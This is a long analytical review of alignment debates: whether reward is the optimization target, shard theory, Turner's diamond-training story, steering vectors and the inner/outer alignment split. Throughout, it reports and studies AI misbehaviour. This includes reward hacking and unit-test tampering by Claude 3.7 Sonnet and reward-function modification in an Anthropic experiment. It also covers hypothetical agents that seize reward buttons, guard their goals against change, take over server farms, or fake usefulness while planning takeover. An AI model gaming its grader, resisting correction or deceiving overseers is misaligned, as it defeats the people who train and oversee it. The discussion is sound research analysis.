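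His story about the pizza is simpler than the algorithm, because in the story the brain identifies which thoughts were responsible for the reward. *Stepping Through Policy Gradients* describes the basic method, REINFORCE, which runs the policy through a whole sequence of actions, multiplies the gradient for every action by the total reward of the sequence, and averages the results over many sequences. If the robot spun around twice before putting the can in the bin, the update makes spinning more likely too. The program separates the useful action from the useless one only after many attempts, some with spinning and some without.

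Developers of language models use close relatives of this rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from people's judgments, names REINFORCE, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the kind of algorithm that made the technique popular. PPO and GRPO replace the raw reward with an estimate of how much better an action did than expected. According to *Group Policy Gradient* (2025), PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO estimates it from a group of samples. Suppose a model writes four answers and only one passes the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so before any further scaling the good answer gets a multiplier of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25.

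This complicates the slogan, popular among Turner's defenders, that reward is just a multiplier on the learning rate. One critic pointed out that in these methods the multiplier estimates how an action affects total future reward, and that researchers developed the methods to produce policies that earn more reward. The critic is right about the researchers' aim, but the multiplier still affects the policy only by changing its parameters, and the policy can come to do well at its task for many reasons.

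### The button and the blue wall

Turner applies his replacement term, "cognition-updater", to the trash-collecting robot that now understands its button. The robot reasons that pressing the button would trigger an update that makes it press the button more often in future. Turner asks why it would want that, since training has strengthened its thoughts about trash but not any wish to have its parameters changed.

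"The robot will seize the button to get reward" sounds like an explanation. Replacing "get reward" with "get its parameters updated" shows that the claim itself needs explaining, but it doesn't show that no explanation exists. Quintin Pope noted that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from giving it values it doesn't endorse. He classed this as seeking power rather than reward. The distinction may matter little to someone standing next to the button, but it matters to a researcher trying to prevent the behavior.

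Turner also considered whether a robot early in training might think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then grab the trash", and have that thought strengthened. He replied that a robot working in a blue room could just as well think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab the trash". Both thoughts would accompany every success, and he saw no reason to single out the one about reward. This reply was sensible for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but Turner has since withdrawn it for language models, which have read a great deal about reward.

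### The argument from selection

Turner uses evolution to answer the common objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

That answer works against anyone who thinks the conclusion follows automatically. It is much less useful as a forecast, because the conclusion could still usually hold despite a single counterexample. Evolution is also an odd case for estimating the odds, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them desire, while a modern language model can explain reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer gwern drew the opposite lesson from the same example. Evolution has no model of the world and doesn't plan, yet it produced people who plan many moves ahead to win at Go. On this view, the lack of planning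 in a training process is little evidence about whether the trained system plans.

Turner replies more directly that, in a maze like the one with red doors, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching doors and for reaching red things. He expects most rewarded behavior to have many correlates like these. An agent that values doors will then do as well in training as one that values reward, so selection can't favor either.

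This depends on reward and proper task completion always coinciding during training. Suppose a program grades a model on 100 coding tasks and wrongly rejects the correct solution to five of them. A model that always writes the correct solution scores 95. A model that works out what the grader will accept could score 100, and the training update would favor it on those five tasks. One commenter on the essay argued more generally that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to beat trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should usually select for reward-seeking over time. Even careful graders make some mistakes, and Turner's maze avoids this problem by assuming a perfect grader.

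Turner replied to a similar argument by saying that trained agents miss available reward all the time. AlphaZero, for example, doesn't play perfect chess. He also imagined that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, could collect an enormous reward by performing one exact sequence of 300 actions. If it had an even chance of getting each action right, it would need about $2^{300}$ attempts to find the sequence, and training can't select for behavior that never occurs. This reply is more convincing for exotic exploits than for ordinary ones, because a grader's mistakes on coding tasks are much easier to find.

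Turner also argues that an agent would protect its existing values. A robot that cares about clean floors can foresee that pressing the reward button would make it care about the button instead, and the floors would stay dirty, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead. The argument assumes that the robot cares about floors before it cares about reward, and the order in which values form is part of what the two sides dispute.

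Human behavior offers evidence both for and against the essay's claim. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and he suspects in a footnote that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. One commenter with a background in neuroscience thinks humans do optimize for reward but do it badly. Yet people also die for their children, and many say they would refuse a machine that simulates a perfect life.

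### Convergence theorems and cocaine

Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbors:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. A large reward in one state raises the value of the states next to it, then of their neighbors, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1,000 fifty steps away still adds about 5 to the value of the present state. If cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, an agent following the finished policy travels there to take it.

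Turner observes that addiction isn't inevitable for people, because their learning doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. The theorems require an agent to try every action, and an agent that did so would soon kill itself. In the discussion, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made the related point that an agent with enough foresight not to drop an anvil on its own head can use the same foresight to avoid an addictive drug.

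This means the theorems don't prove that real agents will wirehead, but such agents still might, because an agent that understands the button can consider pressing it without ever having tried. Turner recommends keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee the effects, as parents would keep cocaine away from a baby. This is hard to do when a coding agent works on the same computer as its tests. One commenter who had worked in computer security guessed that an agent of roughly human ability could easily cheat at current training processes.

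### Agents that plan

gwern asked in what sense a tree search fails to optimize reward. A program that plans this way simulates its possible moves and what would follow, scores the results, and picks the move with the best score. If the scores are rewards, it chooses its actions for their reward. Turner agreed, and in September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. "Model-free" means that the algorithm adjusts the policy from experience without planning through a model of the environment.

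Turner later insisted that the essay's lesson applies to more systems than the essay analyzed. AlphaZero plans, but it usually can't search to the end of the game, so a trained network estimates how good the positions are. Turner says the whole system therefore isn't optimizing reward. Byrnes likewise describes such planners as pursuing a learned value function, which may or may not come to match the reward. gwern replied that the network is only a shortcut for a longer search, and that more searching corrects its mistakes. Go programs that are ahead give up territory to make a win safer, since their reward depends only on whether they win.

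The AlphaZero example rules out simple substitutes for reward, such as capturing as many stones as possible, but it can't separate reward from winning, because in Go they coincide. AlphaZero searches over board positions, and no move can increase its reward except by winning the game. Turner's strict test requires a choice between reward and winning, which AlphaZero never faces.

gwern's better argument is that model-free training can produce a system that adapts to reward on its own. Imagine two levers, of which only the left one pays. A simple network with no memory learns to pull left. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, it goes on pulling left forever. Now train a network with memory by the same method, let the levers swap from time to time, and show it the rewards it has received. After a swap it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, then changes to the right one,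 although nobody has updated its parameters.

So a training rule that contains no planning doesn't guarantee that the trained system will ignore reward. This limits the defense that the September 2023 note provides. It is less clear whether the network with memory is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since obtaining reward is its entire task.

A May 2023 reply to Turner's essay argued that reward is the optimization target of capabilities researchers, who try to make AI systems more capable. These researchers keep the training methods that yield more reward, which adds a second round of selection. The reply accepted a narrower version of Turner's thesis, that current methods do not necessarily produce systems that act to maximize reward. But it predicted that Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment, would produce a maze agent closer to a true reward maximizer than the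 agents in earlier maze experiments. Turner had considered selection by researchers and thought it probably too weak to produce policies whose goal is reward. He said he might accept a bet on the Dreamer prediction.

### What "reward hacking" means

By 2025, language models were cheating on their tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. Olli Järviniemi, who had ranked the essay among the best of its year, withdrew his review and later restored it with a clarification. He still agreed that nobody can assume by definition that models pursue reward, but he now thought reward-seeking was very likely. He cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tampering with unit tests as a real case.

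Turner rejects that reading in his December 2025 retrospective. He traces the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which "reward hacking" covered two kinds of behavior. In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, such as by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible integer. In specification gaming, it finds a solution the designers didn't intend, such as hardcoding the outputs needed to pass a test. Turner says that people have observed almost purely specification gaming, which his essay was never about. He had nearly conceded the point, and had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed.

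The distinction is useful, but his definition makes it less clear-cut than he suggests. A model that hardcodes a test's answers gets reward without completing the task. If it reliably did this even when an honest solution would have earned nothing, it would seem to meet the 2022 standard for a reward optimizer, which doesn't require a model to pursue the reward signal itself. The two falsifiable predictions in the retrospective add the requirement that the system try to influence the signal itself.

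Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of a mistake he admits in his original argument. He had argued that a desire for reward would have to form early to become an agent's main goal, and that early in training an agent wouldn't know what reward is. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He also thinks models may have read that clever AIs always chase reward, and may behave that way as a result. He had noted in the 2022 essay that he hadn't analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

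As evidence that his prediction still holds, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, who tried to nudge Claude step by step toward modifying its own reward function. He reports that Claude did so in just 8 of 33,000 trials (about 0.02%), although the reward function was plainly broken. That rate is far too low to count as the reliable choice that his definition of a reward optimizer requires.

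But the experiment does not cover models that pursue reward without changing the code. As Turner points out, different motives can produce identical behavior, and a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using the phrase loosely, imitating what it has read about AIs, or treating reward as a means to something else. Researchers began to measure such cases more directly in 2026.

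## Shard theory as an alternative to the utility maximizer

Turner argued that trained agents mostly don't pursue reward, which leaves open what they do pursue. In September 2022, he and Quintin Pope proposed an answer based on how people form values. They treat humans as evidence about machines because humans are the only general intelligences whose development anyone has been able to watch. On AXRP in June 2023, Pope's interviewer described the approach as looking for what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

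Turner and Pope think a person's values are a collection of "shards", learned influences on decisions that past reward strengthened and that are active in some contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research center where Turner then worked, uses friendship as its example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In similar situations later, the person feels some pull toward spending time with friends.

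Shard theory assumes that the cortex starts out more or less random and learns both from predicting its own inputs and from reward. Genes supply the reward circuitry and the learning rules, but a child has to learn values such as respect for authority.

### From a sip of juice to a plan

Turner and Pope trace how one value develops, starting with a baby who drinks some juice. The sugar triggers reward, and the baby becomes more likely to grab and drink any juice in front of it. At this stage, the behavior is little more than a reflex.

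Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, so it can represent juice it can't see. One day the baby happens to turn around, sees juice, grabs it and drinks. Reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. After enough repetitions, the thought of juice behind it makes the baby turn. The influence now depends on juice as the baby understands it, rather than on a sweet taste or on reward.

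The same process produces planning. The baby can already predict what many of its movements will do, so reward can strengthen a rule like "make whichever movement will bring the juice pouch into view". But by now it also has shards for toys and friendly adults. A baby that turns toward the juice, then toward an adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so reward reinforces settling on one plan.

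Turner and Pope call this process bidding. The juice shard "bids" for a plan if its activity makes the brain more likely to adopt that plan. Most shards in the theory do no planning of their own, although the word suggests a small agent with a strategy. The juice shard will tend to bring up the memory of how juice tastes if that memory has often led the baby to plan a trip to the juice. Without any such history, the shard is no more likely to bring up that memory than to do anything else.

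In adults, the influences also come to affect one another. Turner gives the example of wanting pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. He has to know this about himself to predict whether he will walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any. Someone who knows it can also avoid passing the bag. In a December 2022 appraisal of the theory, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan describes a person whose concern for health steers them away from a candy store. Their desire for candy is then never activated, so it never receives the reward that would maintain it.

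Chan sketches a small model of this. Give each influence a score and let the agent follow it with a probability that depends on the scores, as the trash-collecting robot did when choosing between its two actions. If health and candy both start at 0, each wins half the time. If the health score climbs to 3 while candy stays at 0, candy wins with probability

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^3} \approx 0.05$$

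So an influence that plans ahead can crowd out one that only reacts, even though both started equally strong.

Several people doubted that human values form this way. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a brain that learns its values from scratch. His objection isn't decisive, because people could inherit differences in their reward circuitry and learn different values as a result. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences in the brain that may make values less tied to particular contexts. Kaj Sotala, who had earlier modeled the mind as a set of competing subagents, pointed out that his model already had parts that bid for control and parts that only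 carried out habits.

### How its predictions differ

Shah showed that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so the useful comparison is between a shard agent and an agent that wants a short, fixed list of things to the same degree in every situation. The second agent will cross town for pretzels if they are worth the trip, and seeing a bag matters only because it tells the agent where pretzels are. A shard agent may care much more about pretzels when it can see the bag. Its values should be strongest in situations like those in which reward formed them.

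Shard theory also predicts that the order of experience matters. Chan illustrates this with a simple learner that starts with a reward estimate of −1 for every path and always takes the path with the highest estimate. If the first path it tries gives a reward of 0.1, it will take that path forever, even if the next one would have given 1. Modern training explores much more, but Turner and Pope expect early rewards to have lasting effects in larger systems too.

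The most important difference for alignment is how much partial success helps. According to the coherence argument, even a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous. Turner thinks an agent with many values leaves more room for error, because its decisions are a compromise among those values, and the more there are, the greater the chance that some match ours. He would rather have a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe than a 20% chance of all of it. An agent whose utility is proportional to its share of the universe would take the gamble, since the expected share is twice as large.

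Wentworth wasn't convinced that having many shards helps. If every shard is an imperfect stand-in for what the designers wanted, the shards may well fail together, because circumstances that make one stand-in fail tend to make others fail too. An AI with separate shards for smiling people, grateful people and people who report being happy could satisfy all three by drugging everybody. Having many values is reassuring only if at least one of them is close to right and has enough influence to block such plans.

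### Would the shards merge into a utility function?

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the same forums, asked whether a shard agent would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer anyway. Turner largely agreed. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream at work about dogs, so it does its job badly and ends up with fewer diamonds and no more time with dogs. By the standards of both shards, it would do better to stop daydreaming. Given time and the ability to change itself, the agent would remove such conflicts one after another.

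Removing waste takes the agent only part of the way. Suppose one plan yields 4 diamonds and 2 hours with dogs, while another yields 2 diamonds and 4 hours. Neither plan is wasteful, so to rank them the agent needs a rate of exchange:

$$U = \text{diamonds} + k \cdot \text{hours with dogs}$$

With $k = 0.5$ the first plan wins 5 to 4, and with $k = 2$ the second wins 10 to 8. Until something fixes $k$, the agent's preferences are incomplete in Thornley's sense. Turner calls the settlement a values handshake, and the shards' influence at the time would determine its terms.

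Turner considers his concession mild because the agent chooses the utility function according to its existing values. The agent wouldn't adopt a function whose best outcome was a universe tiled with tiny, dog-like squiggles if it could foresee that result. It also wouldn't put much effort into working out what to do in bizarre situations it never expects to meet. Dai replied that a single explicit function would be the surest way to prevent future conflicts and would make it easier to merge with other agents. He also worried that the shards might choose badly, that their choice might suit the AI and not us, or that competition might force AIs to become maximizers before they were ready.

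A commenter on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that the shards most closely tied to an agent's reasoning about itself would dominate the others. The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, but doesn't consider eating it a moral good and expects to plan around the urge. An AI could likewise plan around its concern for safety, while curiosity or the pursuit of power guided its reflection. The essay *Broad picture of human values* goes furthest toward reconciling shard theory with the utility maximizer. It describes people as sharing one underlying utility function that stays stable across lifetimes and cultures, and uses shard theory to explain why their behavior still varies so widely.

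Another critic complained that shard theorists were so busy rebutting the utility maximizer that they ignored the best question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from them. That was a bit unfair to Turner, who had written about it, but the theory does leave a gap between the simple reflexes it describes at one end and something like negotiators at the other. One commenter said this repeated the old problem on a smaller scale, because nobody knew how a shard turned into a rational agent, just as nobody had known how a bag of heuristics did. Turner thought the gap was somewhat smaller but still substantial.

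If Turner is right about the handshake, shard theory and the utility-maximizer picture differ mainly on how an agent comes to have a utility function. Shard theory predicts that training history decides which utility function the agent ends up with, and that the agent can be quite capable for a long time before it has one. It does not imply that the finished agent will be safe.

### Training an AI to value diamonds

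Later in 2022 Turner tested the theory by trying to write a plausible story in which ordinary training produces an AI that makes a great many diamonds. Researchers at Soares's institute had long used diamonds as a practice problem, because they are much easier to describe than human values. Turner relaxed the problem further by not requiring his AI to maximize diamonds and by allowing it to kill everyone in the story, as long as it really cared about diamonds. He warned readers that he was making up details and that many would turn out to be wrong.

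The training goes roughly as follows:

1. A large network learns to predict text, images and other data, which gives it a concept of a diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them.
2. Trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond. They also put a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object in its place, and penalize the robot for approaching those. It doesn't yet know that it is in training, so it can't fake its responses.
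3. The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. A diamond waits at the end of each one.
4. Trainers offer gambles. Taking two certain diamonds earns negative reward, while taking a 50% chance of five earns positive reward. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this pushes the AI toward wanting more of them.
5. The AI comes to understand its own training and protects its concern for diamonds, for the same reason that the robot that cares about clean floors leaves its button alone.

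By the end, the AI also has weaker shards for power, games, human approval and reward. The reward shard fits Turner's guess in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents will value reward secondarily. The AI takes over the world's server farms, its shards complete their handshake, and it makes lots of diamonds.

Turner's AI starts out as a bundle of habits but, as in Omohundro's account, ends up seizing resources and guarding its goals against change. Turner disagrees with the older picture more about how an AI gets its goals, and whether people can influence them, than about what a capable AI does once it has them.

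Turner listed five open questions, including whether the diamond shard will form and whether it will survive when the AI realizes that it is a program spread over many servers rather than a robot. He thought these looked like normal research problems, whereas he considered building a test that a superintelligence couldn't exploit close to impossible.

### Objections to the diamond story

Soares first objected that this training wouldn't produce a general intelligence. Learning to approach diamonds doesn't teach a robot to think, and an environment that forces it to think will also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his curriculum does require thinking and always ends at a diamond, so the AI can acquire other goals without losing the diamond goal. He also suggested how the AI might surpass the people it imitated. Simple statistical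 formulas often beat human experts given the same facts, because experts notice what matters but weight it badly. Reward could similarly reweight the skills the AI had copied.

Soares also expected the AI to end up with nearby goals, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these goals would replace the diamond goal rather than exist alongside it. He agreed that one of the main ways the story could fail is that the diamond shard doesn't form properly.

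Wentworth made this problem more precise. Suppose trainers reward the AI 1,000 times for approaching a diamond, and 20 of the diamonds are convincing fakes. "Approach diamonds" accounts for 980 of those rewards, while "approach whatever looks like a diamond to a person" accounts for all 1,000. Training would favor the second rule wherever the two rules differ. Someone replied that networks usually memorize a few exceptions before they work out the hidden process that produced them, and that people, including neuroscientists, don't usually pursue the activity of their own reward circuits. Turner thought the AI would come to value both real diamonds and lookalikes, but value the lookalikes less because few tasks would depend on them. He didn't consider that a full answer and said he would think about it more. How bad the problem is depends on how often and how systematically the trainers make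 mistakes.

Soares's most serious objection concerns what happens when the AI reflects on its values. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet someone could still drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. A person who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant strangers as much as about people nearby, or to care less about both. Soares sees no reason to expect that an AI resolving such conflicts will end up valuing diamonds. Even a value that strongly shapes its everyday behavior may be overridden on reflection by a doubt that rarely affected what it did.

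Turner answered that an agent which mostly decides by counting diamonds won't adopt a utility function that produces none. In his view, values disappear under reflection for an understandable reason, usually that they clash with other powerful values. This is a good argument if diamonds are the AI's main concern when it begins to reflect, but Turner assumes that they are, and Soares doubts it.

Other commenters on the critique looked to human history for evidence. One asked whether people stop having children as they grow smarter and more powerful, given that evolution gave them many smaller drives instead of a single desire to spread their genes. Another noted that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because they spend the effort on other things they value. The first commenter replied that most people in rich countries still don't give up parenthood for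 a degree. The smaller drives seem to have partly kept people having children, which is roughly what Turner would predict. No one knows how well they would do so under far greater changes.

Turner told Soares that he wasn't offering an impressive new alignment technique and was proposing that we don't need one. A story is weak support for such a strong claim. Another reader asked how anyone could find out, before building the AI, whether values form so robustly that most of the choices in the training plan don't matter.

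### Which claims are new

Chan's appraisal divides shard theory into nine claims that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. He was sympathetic to the project and praised its ambition. The table lists his reservations and shows how widely other researchers share each claim.

| Claim | Standing | Chan's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents consist of shards | Distinctive | No precise definition, and no procedure for finding a shard |
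| Shards concern things in the agent's model of the world | Widely shared in outline | Few |
| Shards bid for plans | Fairly distinctive | Nothing on how the planner works or how bids add up |
| Reward describes an agent's goal poorly | Shared in a weak form | Broad training may remove every stand-in except reward |
| Shards that plan will take control | Partly shared | They might merge instead |
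| Values depend on the order of training but little on architecture | Shared for order, doubtful for architecture | Small networks with different designs learn different methods |
| Trainers can reliably choose an agent's final values | Distinctive and doubtful | True in principle, hard in practice |
| Goals that generalize wrongly aren't a separate problem | Distinctive | The usual split still helps researchers divide their work |
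| The theory describes human values | Disputed | It doesn't match his own inner experience |

The diamond story depends most on the claim that trainers can choose an agent's final values. Early experience could shape values strongly but so chaotically that nobody could use it to aim for a particular result. Chan's evidence comes from tiny networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face by combining waves of different frequencies. Four networks with the same design, data and settings but different random starting points settled on different sets of waves. Three used four main frequencies and one used three. A network with a simpler design used up to 50.

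This shows that training can be sensitive to small things, but it provides little direct evidence about values, since all these networks learned to add. A trainer may not care which waves an AI uses to recognize diamonds, as long as it wants diamonds. Still, Chan's examples are evidence against assuming that design hardly matters.

His doubt about reward is more basic. As an AI trains on more kinds of tasks, fewer things besides reward are common to every success. An AI that only solves mazes could value reaching the exit, but writing poems and preparing tax returns have no exit to reach. Training on all three could favor an AI that tries to work out what earns reward. In the diamond story, Turner avoids this by putting a diamond at the end of every task. Companies that train commercial models have no such common object, so Chan's argument applies to them more directly.

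### Mazes and steering vectors

Chan recommended testing the theory in small networks and suggested some maze-solving agents that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and several others studied one of these agents in early 2023. The agent, shown as a mouse, had earned reward in training for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

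The network represents the maze as a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. The team found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. By changing a single number in one of these channels, the researchers could steer the mouse toward a square they chose, though with only partial control. Turner later cited the study as evidence that real networks develop several shards that depend on the situation.

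Shard theory suggested what to look for, and the team collected predictions from other people before publishing its results. But an agent with a single utility function that valued both cheese and the corner would also sometimes go to each. More tellingly, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path. An agent weighing the cheese against the effort of reaching it would consider the length of the walk, but it shouldn't matter that the cheese was just behind a wall. This looks more like an influence that a nearby cue triggers. The evidence still comes from one small network, and a researcher who had never heard of shards could have described that network as a set of heuristics.

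The team had also found that it could make the mouse ignore the cheese by subtracting one pattern of internal activity from another. In May 2023 Turner and others applied the same idea to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", took the difference between its internal activations $h$ at an early layer, and added five times that difference while the model processed a new prompt:

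$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{prompt}} + 5\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

When given a sentence that began "I hate you because", the altered model continued it affectionately. The team called the method activation addition. Its advantage was that it needed only a couple of short prompts and no further training.

The method's success is weak evidence for shard theory, because the method works whether or not language models contain shards. It requires only that some directions in a network's activations correspond to recognizable topics or attitudes. Many researchers already believed this, and others had edited activations in related ways. Shard theory did help motivate the work, since someone who thinks of a model as a bundle of influences will naturally try turning one of them up.

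Steering of this kind became a common research tool. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used similar differences to track and adjust traits such as sycophancy in language models, and the company used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. Steering has been less successful as a way to improve models. Turner's group at Google DeepMind reported in January 2025 that its steering vectors had raised the truthfulness scores of some Gemini models by more than 10%. On a newer version of Gemini, well-written prompts worked as well, and the group ended the project.

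The theory itself seems to have stalled much earlier. Turner has said that he got stuck and burned out before getting past the "101-level content". Some readers told him that everyone already knew this material, or that they had invented it long before, and he felt that they hadn't understood it. He also came to think that theoretical progress mattered less than checking whether real networks have shards at all, so he turned to experiments. He hasn't disowned the theory, and he was pleasantly surprised when the forum's review of its 2022 essays showed that more people valued the shard posts than he had realized. But the theory still lacks the precise definition of a shard that Chan asked for.

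## The inner–outer split and the difficulty of sorting failures by it

Chan defended the inner–outer split by arguing that it helps researchers divide their work. It can do this only if they agree whether a given failure is outer or inner. They often don't, partly because the definitions have changed since 2019.

### Three versions of the definitions

Hubinger and colleagues called the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the criterion it scores networks on, such as average total reward, the base objective. If the trained network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is intended as the opposite of "meta"), the criterion it scores its own options on is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is one that happened to do well in training.

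A system counts as an optimizer only if it searches internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguished the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, though a useless one ("behave like a bottle cap"), much like Shah's twitching robot. Only a system that searches has a mesa-objective, so a network that doesn't search can't have an inner alignment problem in the 2019 sense.

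People soon used "inner alignment" more loosely, for any case in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong thing. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger (2020) tried to restore the narrow meaning. He later revised the definitions of both inner and outer alignment again, and Turner quotes that version in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*.

| Version | Outer alignment | Inner alignment |
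|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The base objective matches what the programmers intend | The mesa-objective matches the base objective |
| 2020 | Every model that performs optimally on the objective, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned | A mesa-optimizer that pursued its mesa-objective perfectly would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective |
| By 2022 | Finding a reward or loss function such that a model that optimizes for it would be desirable | Making a case that training will produce a model that optimizes for that function |

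An agent is "intent aligned" if it would do nothing people consider bad or dangerous if it pursued its behavioral objective without mistakes. In the 2020 version, outer and inner alignment together guarantee only intent alignment. A system with both can still cause a disaster through incompetence, so Hubinger added capability robustness, the ability to pursue the behavioral objective well in unfamiliar situations. He also introduced objective robustness for the looser meaning of inner alignment, which covers networks that don't search. One reader found these terms hard to apply to a well-meaning AI researcher who unknowingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's intentions are fine, but it isn't clear what capability they lack.

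In 2019, "inner" and "outer" alignment described gaps between objectives in a trained system. By 2022, in the latest version of the split, they described two tasks that a developer faces only after deciding to build a model that optimizes for its reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a supposed inner failure comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, until it completed them competently. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random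 places the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so a raw success rate is misleading. For *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, another group trained an agent for the same number of steps on the same number of levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

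Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. But PPO's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Showing a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. So the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, without either learning about the coin.

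The case for calling this an inner failure is that the reward depended only on the coin, so an agent that runs past the coin does badly by the standard used to train it.

The case for calling it outer is that running right earned full reward on every training level, and nothing in the data separated the coin from the end of the level. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues more generally that if the base optimizer did its job, a failure to carry over from training to deployment is always an outer failure. Applied to evolution, this view makes birth control an outer failure and masturbation an inner one.

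These descriptions agree about what happened but differ over whether "the training objective" means only the rule that rewards coins or also includes the levels it was applied to. Under the 2019 definitions, the failure may be neither inner nor outer. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization, since nobody showed that the network searches. Under the 2020 definitions, it is a failure of objective robustness, and again it is an inner failure only if the network searches. Even then, someone would have to decide whether the network's objective was to reach the wall or to move right.

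Langosco and colleagues' own definition avoids looking inside the network. They take the path $\tau$ that a system follows in a new environment and ask how probable it would be under two mixtures:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over goals an agent might pursue, $d$ ranges over "devices" (fixed rules for reacting to what the system observes), and $\eta$ is the prior probability of each. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward but the agent mixture explains its path better than the device mixture does. In a test on constructed paths in a 20-by-20 grid, a path straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a mostly random path had a probability of about 0.07. This approach is close to Fernandez's proposal that a system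 is goal-directed when treating it as goal-directed best predicts its behavior. Outside toy grids, though, the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

### Shah's quiz

A program computes the reward in CoinRun, so it can also compute the reward for coin positions that never came up in training. With human feedback, it is harder to say what the reward would be in situations outside training. In January 2023 Shah published *Categorizing failures as “outer” or “inner” misalignment is often confused*, which begins with a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the quiz, an AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and earns a reward each time programmers merge one. The programmers merge the requests they judge useful, and in training their judgment is always correct. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people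 to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

A majority called this outer misalignment. Shah also gave them a version which added that the AI had noticed it was in training, was already planning to take over the world, and wrote useful code to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But the extra detail is consistent with the original story, so someone who is sure that the longer version is inner can't also be sure that the shorter one is outer.

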